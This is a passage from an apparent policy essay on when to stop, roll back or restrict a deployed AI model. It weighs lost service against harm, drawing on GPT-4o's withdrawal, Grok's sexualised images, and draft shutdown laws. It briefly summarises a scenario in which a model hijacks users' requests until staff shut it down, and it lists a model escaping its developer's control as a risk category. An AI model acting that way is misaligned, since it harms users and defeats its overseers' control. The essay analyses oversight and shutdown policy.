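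A rollback would have been more disruptive after six months, because customers had built products around the update by then. A rollback also works only if the earlier version lacks the fault. If that is unclear, *Deployment Corrections* suggests that the developer may have to withdraw earlier versions too.

OpenAI's second withdrawal of GPT-4o was part of a product launch and didn't follow an incident. On 7 August 2025, the company introduced GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT without advance notice. Willison (2025) reports in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that users complained at once. One, who relied on GPT-4o for creative work and "emotional nuance", wrote that these felt different in GPT-5. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users had it.

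GPT-5 was better at reasoning and programming, so an analyst who measured function by test scores would have recorded a gain on 7 August, even though the change was a loss for these users. A developer that replaces a flawed model with a safer and more capable one should expect some of the same complaints.

Harm and function are also hard to separate in this case. Days before the launch, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The warmth that people missed may have helped most of them and harmed a few, and a developer can't easily remove it for only those few.

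OpenAI (2026) finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and that it had used the intervening months to improve the personality of newer models. The delay probably reduced the loss. But OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users, so if the 0.1% is a share of all users, the share among those who could choose it was higher. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so even 0.1% could mean several hundred thousand people.

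### Grok's image tools

The social network X was slower to act. Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an account there that alters photographs at users' request and posts the results publicly. From 31 December 2025, large numbers of people asked it to undress women and children in real photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women.

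On 8 January, X restricted image creation on the Grok account to paying users. The number of images fell considerably, but anyone who paid could still create them. Lawmakers and victims called the step "insulting" and "not effective", as Nolan reported in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (2026).

X announced stronger limits on 14 January. It said that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that X would block the generation of such images wherever they were illegal (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok altogether. A day after the announcement, The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the editing block wasn't yet working.

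Some evidence suggests that the limits on X had an effect. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that about half of the images in a sample from around New Year showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January, the share had fallen below 10%. Charging for the feature would mainly reduce the number of images, so the fall in the share suggests that X had also begun filtering requests before it announced the block.

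Grok's own app and website still produced far more explicit images, including full nudity. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding images made with Grok of people who appeared to be minors. X's limits removed much of the harm from public posting, which had spread the images widely, but people could still make them through Grok's app and website.

The delay probably did more damage than the choice of measure. If the 1.8 million images were spread evenly over the nine days, removing image generation after the third day would have prevented about 1.2 million of them. Grok had posted about 35,000 images a day in the nine days before the surge, so the ordinary service lost over those six days would have been roughly 210,000 images, some of them also sexualised. Grok could have kept answering questions in text throughout.

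### When a short stop costs less than a long restriction

In the epidemic model, moderate restrictions scored worst because they made the disruption last so long. A long restriction on an AI model can also lose more service than a short stop. Running at 60% of normal function for 20 days loses the equivalent of 8 days of service (0.4 × 20), while a full stop of three days loses 3.

This comparison assumes that stopping the model shortens the repair from 20 days to three. Epidemics last longer under moderate restrictions because of how disease spreads, but a software repair takes as long as the engineers need. A company that has lost all its revenue from a model has more reason to hurry than one that has lost some of it. But Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, even though Anthropic had strong reason to hurry and the government was involved throughout. If the repair takes 20 days either way, stopping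 the model loses 20 days of service, while restricting it still loses 8.

The analyst also has to add the harm that continues under the restriction. Suppose that the fault, left alone, does as much harm each day as losing 1.5 days of service, and that a full stop prevents all of that harm. The figures in the table are in days of service.

| Response | Lost service | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
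| Full stop, repair takes 3 days | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Full stop, repair takes 20 days | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 60% function for 20 days, half the harm remains | 8 | 15 | 23 |
| 60% function for 20 days, a tenth of the harm remains | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| 98% function for 20 days, a hundredth of the harm remains | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A blunt restriction that leaves half the harm is worse than even the long stop. A precise filter is better than either stop, because it removes nearly all the harm and hardly affects anyone else. So the epidemic result applies to AI models only when the only available restriction is blunt and a full stop would be short.

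A filter that attackers keep getting around most resembles the epidemic's slow middle, because the harm and the restrictions both continue as the developer patches one gap and attackers find another. Even a precise filter loses a lot of service over time if it is permanent. One that removes 2% of function loses as much service in 150 days as a three-day stop. Fable 5's new filter also blocks some harmless coding requests, and that loss will continue unless Anthropic can make the filter more accurate.

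### Stopping to investigate

Early in an incident, the developer often doesn't know whether the fault is real. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it is, and that a real fault causes 200 units of harm a day. Stopping the model loses 8 units of service a day. Investigators will know after 2 days whether the fault is real, and if it is, a repair will be ready on day 20. For the first 2 days, running the model therefore causes expected harm of 0.05 × 200 = 10 units a day.

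| Response | First 2 days | Next 18 days | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop first, restart if the fault isn't real | 16 | 7.2 | 23.2 |
| Run while investigating, stop if the fault is real | 20 | 7.2 | 27.2 |
| Stop for all 20 days | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Run for all 20 days | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The 7.2 units are the 5% chance of having to stop for another 18 days (0.05 × 18 × 8). They are the same in the first two rows, so only the first two days separate those options. Stopping first is better when the chance of a real fault, p, satisfies:

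p > 8/200 = 4%

Below 4%, keeping the model running during the investigation is better than stopping it. The length of the investigation doesn't affect this threshold, because each extra day increases the harm from running and the service lost by stopping in the same proportion.

Most of the benefit comes from investigating at all. Either of the first two options leads to less than a fifth of the loss from stopping throughout, and they differ by only 4 units. If each stop also breaks customers' products in ways that take work to repair, running while investigating becomes the better choice once this one-off loss exceeds about 4.2 units, roughly the loss from being offline for half a day.

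*Deployment Corrections* recommends a low threshold for gentle responses, such as filters, and a high one for shutdown, because frequent false alarms are disruptive. A high threshold is sensible for long shutdowns but could be a mistake for a two-day stop. In the example, the developer should stop the model even though the alarm is false 19 times out of 20.

A rough filter can lead to a smaller total loss than either option while the developer investigates. Suppose the developer has one ready that removes 90% of the harm and reduces service by 1.6 units a day. Over the first two days, the expected loss is 2 units of harm and 3.2 of service. If the developer then stops the model only when the fault is real, the expected total is 12.4, about half the total for stopping first.

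That filter would be far too weak once investigators had confirmed the fault. To be better than stopping the model, it has to remove only 36% of the harm during the investigation, because the harm probably isn't happening, but about 97% after the fault is confirmed. A developer should therefore decide again once investigators know whether the fault is real, and shouldn't keep a temporary filter just because nothing has visibly gone wrong.

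A filter's block rate can also overstate how much harm it prevents. If the filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times still has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. That risk matters little for spam but a great deal when one answer is enough to do the damage.

Another scenario in *Deployment Corrections* suggests a way to investigate faults that show up only in real use. A model starts giving customers answers unrelated to their questions, and an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a small group of essential users. Staff study the faulty answers this group receives, discover within hours that someone or something is hijacking requests, and shut the model down completely. They later trace the hijacking to the model itself. The essential users bear the risk during those hours, so the developer would need their agreement in advance.

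In the scenario, the chief executive is asleep, but the company's written plan lets the head of the security team order the shutdown alone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for the industry to write standard plans covering when to revoke access or roll back a model, and to test them in exercises before companies adopt them widely.

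## Who may order a shutdown, and who sets the weights

A company can write down in advance which employee may shut a model down, but most governments haven't settled which official may. The United States stopped Fable 5 with export controls, which are meant to limit foreign access to technology. In August 2026, senators asked the administration which laws it would use for such restrictions and who decides on a model's "continued deployment" (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). By October, the administration had a system for approving models but hadn't published its rules. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear even which models the system covered.

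### What the laws and bills allow

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Who could stop a deployed model | On what ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Law | European Commission | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Law | Neither sets up a shutdown order | They require safety frameworks and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Bill, since revised | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk |
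| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Department of Homeland Security | Possible catastrophic harm |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Secretary of Commerce | Serious and immediate danger |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Federal government | The model is dangerous; release also needs approval |

The European power is the broadest of those already enacted. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Withdrawal is a much harsher measure, but the clause on it sets no evidence test beyond the general one in the table.

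A developer could argue that withdrawing a model is not "appropriate" if hospitals depend on it. European courts generally ask whether a milder measure would have worked, so lost service could count indirectly, but the article does not require the Commission to estimate it. The procedure favours partial measures. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls withdrawal and recall the most extreme case. The Commission's AI Office may hold talks with the provider before requesting anything, and if the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. A recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) gives providers procedural rights from the EU's product rules, which normally include a chance to respond before officials act.

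Article 20 of the same law covers AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate", and the provider chooses which, at least at first. Shelby notes that the main duties for these systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down promptly and to describe when they would do so. They would also have had to consider, as appropriate, whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill would have counted lost service to a power grid that depended on a model, but not to a marketing firm. That limit is sensible if the aim is to protect people who could be badly hurt. The bill didn't specify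 how much disruption could justify a given amount of harm.

After the dispute over SB 1047, state bills shifted away from liability and towards transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours to report safety incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. These deadlines get information to the government quickly, but the company still decides whether the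 model stays on.

The bills before Congress would change that. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes a duty to keep the means to slow, suspend or shut down the most advanced systems. The SAFE AI Act would give officials "targeted emergency authority", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors' announcement mentions AI's threat to critical infrastructure, but not the possibility that infrastructure might stop working without a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, while most of the bill would take effect after 18 months.

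The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before an advanced model's release. Nobody depends on a model at that point, so refusing approval disrupts users much less than withdrawing the model a year later. But approval can't be refused over a flaw that nobody finds until after release.

### A benefit test in the FRONTIER Act

The July version of the FRONTIER Act comes closest to a combined score. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an independent organisation would ordinarily assess whether a very large developer's safeguards ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and the definition of that risk does not mention benefits.

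Taken literally, the ordinary test favours keeping a model on. The benefits are everything the model is expected to do for people, including work that substitutes would recover. But when the danger is a weapon, the risk covers only help that is "not otherwise publicly available". The test therefore discounts harm for attackers' alternatives without discounting service for users' alternatives. In the break-even rule, this amounts to dropping the factor (1 − s):

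h\* = u / (1 − q)

When u is 10 and q and s are both 0.8, the daily harm that justifies stopping the model rises from 10 to 50. The bill could correct this by counting only the benefits that users would lose. It would also have to specify whether rivals' models count as publicly available, since developers could otherwise each cite the others' models.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million per death or serious injury. The two thresholds are alternative triggers and not an official exchange rate, but they show roughly how the drafters compared lives with property. For comparison, the US Department of Transportation valued a prevented death at $13.2 million in 2023.

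The phrase "in a single incident" excludes harm that accumulates over many incidents. A model that seriously injured one person a week would not meet the definition, however long it ran. The sexualised images from Grok would not meet it either. Officials would need another law to deal with either case, or would have to rely on the developer.

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had given lawmakers a draft bill with nearly the same figures. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic called the proposals sensible and said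 it had been promoting them since June.

Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) accused the draft of letting technology firms dictate acceptable body counts. That is a little unfair, since the wording follows California's law and elected legislators use similar numbers. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) makes the better objection that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. A threshold protects the public when it obliges officials to act, but it mostly protects developers when it forbids officials to act below it, and a developer proposed this one.

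### What companies have promised

Because SB 53 makes the published frameworks binding, a company's own promises are the nearest thing California has to a rule on withdrawing a model. In its October 2024 policy, which it has since rewritten, Anthropic promised to replace a deployed model with a less capable one if the model needed stronger protection than the company could quickly provide. In August 2025, xAI promised to shut a system down temporarily if leaving it on would "materially and unjustifiably" increase the chance of a catastrophe. The word "unjustifiably" leaves room to argue that a system's usefulness justifies a higher risk.

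Google DeepMind's 2025 framework provides for updating a model's safeguards after release but contains no comparable promise to withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly and to check that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. This policy relies on the earlier argument that attackers have alternatives, and it leaves the developer to judge whether that argument applies.

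Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, refers most clearly to customers who depend on a model. It says that in a safety emergency, the company would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers responsibly, and would support those affected. None of these documents appears to require the company to find out which customers couldn't manage without a model, or to limit how much harm could be excused for the sake of keeping the service running.

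### How long a bank can do without a supplier

Financial regulators have made the customers do this work. A British bank has to identify its important services, set an impact tolerance for each, and list the people and systems each one needs. It also has to show that it could stay within the tolerance during a severe but plausible disruption. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, has similar requirements. It also requires firms to write and test plans for leaving technology suppliers that support critical functions. Shelby points out that both sets of rules cover an AI model that supports a financial service.

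Someone deciding whether to stop a model would get better evidence of dependence from these records than from the developer's user count. Suppose that without the model, a bank can screen payments for four hours, handle insurance claims for three days and draft letters for a month. A two-day shutdown would breach only the tolerance for payment screening. The authority could let approved users continue screening payments and stop all other uses.

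The rules also discourage banks from exaggerating, because a bank that reports a very short tolerance for disruption has to pay for a fallback that works that quickly. A developer can exaggerate its customers' dependence without paying anything, and doing so strengthens its case for staying online.

A fallback written into a plan may not exist in practice. In Shelby's example, a bank replaces its fixed rules for flagging suspicious payments with a machine-learning model. If it scraps the old rules, it has nothing to return to. Another firm keeps a call centre that could take over from its AI assistant, but cuts staff to save money until the centre can no longer cope. Shelby argues that a fallback counts only if the firm pays for it, keeps people competent to run it and practises using it.

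Backup plans can also fail when many firms rely on the same provider. Suppose ten banks use one model and each plans to switch to the same second provider, which has spare capacity for four. Every bank passes its own test, but six would have no replacement if the authorities withdrew the model. Individual banks can't see this shortfall, which is one reason the British Treasury can designate suppliers whose failure would threaten the financial system. Shelby reports that commentators expect large AI and cloud companies to be among them. But these rules cover only finance, and a hospital using the same model may have declared nothing.

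### A death against six minutes

Even perfect records of dependence don't establish how much lost work equals an injury. Suppose that withdrawing a model would cost a million users six minutes each per day. That is 100,000 hours, or $3 million a day if an hour is worth $30. Leaving the model on is expected to cause one death every ten days that a shutdown would prevent. If V is the value placed on preventing a death, stopping is better when:

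0.1 × V > $3 million

So the score favors stopping only if V is above $30 million. At the Department of Transportation's value of $13.2 million, or even the $20 million implied by the FRONTIER Act, the score supports leaving the model on while it kills about 36 people a year.

Many people would reject that result whatever the value of V, because no user loses more than six minutes a day. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a worker trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room, receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon argues that the station should free him at once however many people are watching, because no viewer's loss comes close to his.

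In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Alastair Norcross argues against the view that no number of small conveniences can outweigh a death. A lower speed limit would save lives and cause only small delays, yet few people think that governments must keep lowering it, which is hard to explain if the view is right.

An AI incident usually resembles the roads more than the transmitter room, because nobody knows in advance who will be hurt. But most people who face the risks of driving also benefit from the roads. If an intruder empties someone's bank account with a model's help, the victim may never have used that model. A trade-off that users might accept for themselves is harder to justify when other people bear the harm.

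The developer is badly placed to set V. It has most of the data on what users would lose, and it earns money each day the model runs. It may be tempted to add its lost sales to the service side. If u already measures the full value of the work, adding those sales counts the same money twice, because customers keep whatever they stop paying.

With an explicit score, anyone who would stop the model in the example must set V above $30 million, dispute the estimates, or refuse to add up small losses. An auditor can check the first two and ask for reasons for the third, but has nothing to check if a developer says only that it has "balanced safety and continuity."

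The figures can look more certain than they are. If the true rate of preventable deaths could be ten times higher or lower, the break-even V runs from $3 million to $300 million. At a V of $13.2 million, the decision changes once the rate passes one death every 4.4 days, which is well within the range of possible rates. The developer should then publish the point at which the decision changes and the evidence on each side of it, because a single score would hide both.

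People who object to any trade-off between harm and lost service can point to existing limits, such as rules against selling medicine known to be contaminated. But a rigid limit can hurt the people it is meant to protect, as the American drug shortages showed.

### Conditions for using a score

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, combines a limit with a trade-off. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as generally intolerable for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. Below that, companies must keep reducing the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction. It also treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. The American bills also use the figure of 50 people but give no frequency.

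An AI model would need limits on both individual risk and total deaths. If the 36 deaths a year fall randomly among 300 million people, each person's risk is about 1 in 8 million. That would not breach any individual limit, so a limit on total deaths would have to cover this case. If all the deaths fall among 100,000 hospital patients, each patient's risk is about 1 in 2,700, which breaches the individual limit, and the model has to stop whatever its score.

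Nobody could confirm a frequency like once in 5,000 years by watching a model, because being 95% confident from a clean record alone would take about 15,000 years. The limit for catastrophic misuse therefore has to depend on tests of what the model can do, such as whether it gives a novice working help with a biological weapon.

The weights have to be set before anyone knows what decision they will lead to. In the example, a developer choosing V after the incident could pick $25 million, describe that as generous, and keep the model running. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar approach in frontier safety policies, where developers commit in advance to particular measures if a model reaches a dangerous capability. Officials could still revise the weights between incidents as values or evidence changed.

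Someone without a stake in the revenue should apply the weights. Under the July FRONTIER bill, the developer would hire the organisation that assesses it, though the government would license that organisation. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the results. That helps, but a developer that chooses its evaluator can still replace it the next year. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three main bills. Government evaluators could also be biased, especially if their government wants its own companies to win an AI race. A public body could assign private evaluators and pay them from a levy on all developers, which might reduce both problems.

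The FRONTIER bill puts time limits on suspending a model, but permission to keep running a faulty one should also expire. A provisional suspension would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The bill as summarised gives people harmed by a model that stays on no equivalent right to demand a hearing.

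The length of a permission can follow from the harm it allows. If H is the most additional harm that the judge will accept and h₊ is a deliberately high estimate of daily harm, the permission should last no longer than:

T = H / h₊

If the judge will accept two further serious injuries and the high estimate is one injury every ten days, the developer gets 20 days. If better monitoring lowered the high estimate to one every 30 days, the developer would get 60 days. The developer would then gain by measuring the harm carefully, which the aircraft and medicine regulators failed to ensure. If even one further death would be too many, the formula doesn't help and the model should stop.

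An authority that grants permission should publish the weights, both estimates and the reasons for its decision. It can keep the jailbreak secret and still disclose how many people it expects the model to hurt. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* adds that a shutdown power is of little use unless someone has defined the evidence that triggers it, named who may act and tested the procedure.

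Companies will resist publishing an estimate of deaths, and they have some reason to. The economist W. Kip Viscusi (2000) found in experiments that mock jurors tended to punish a company more severely if it had weighed safety costs against lives before an accident. A law that requires the calculation might therefore have to limit how courts can use it. The EU's code of practice has a narrow version of this protection, under which reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.
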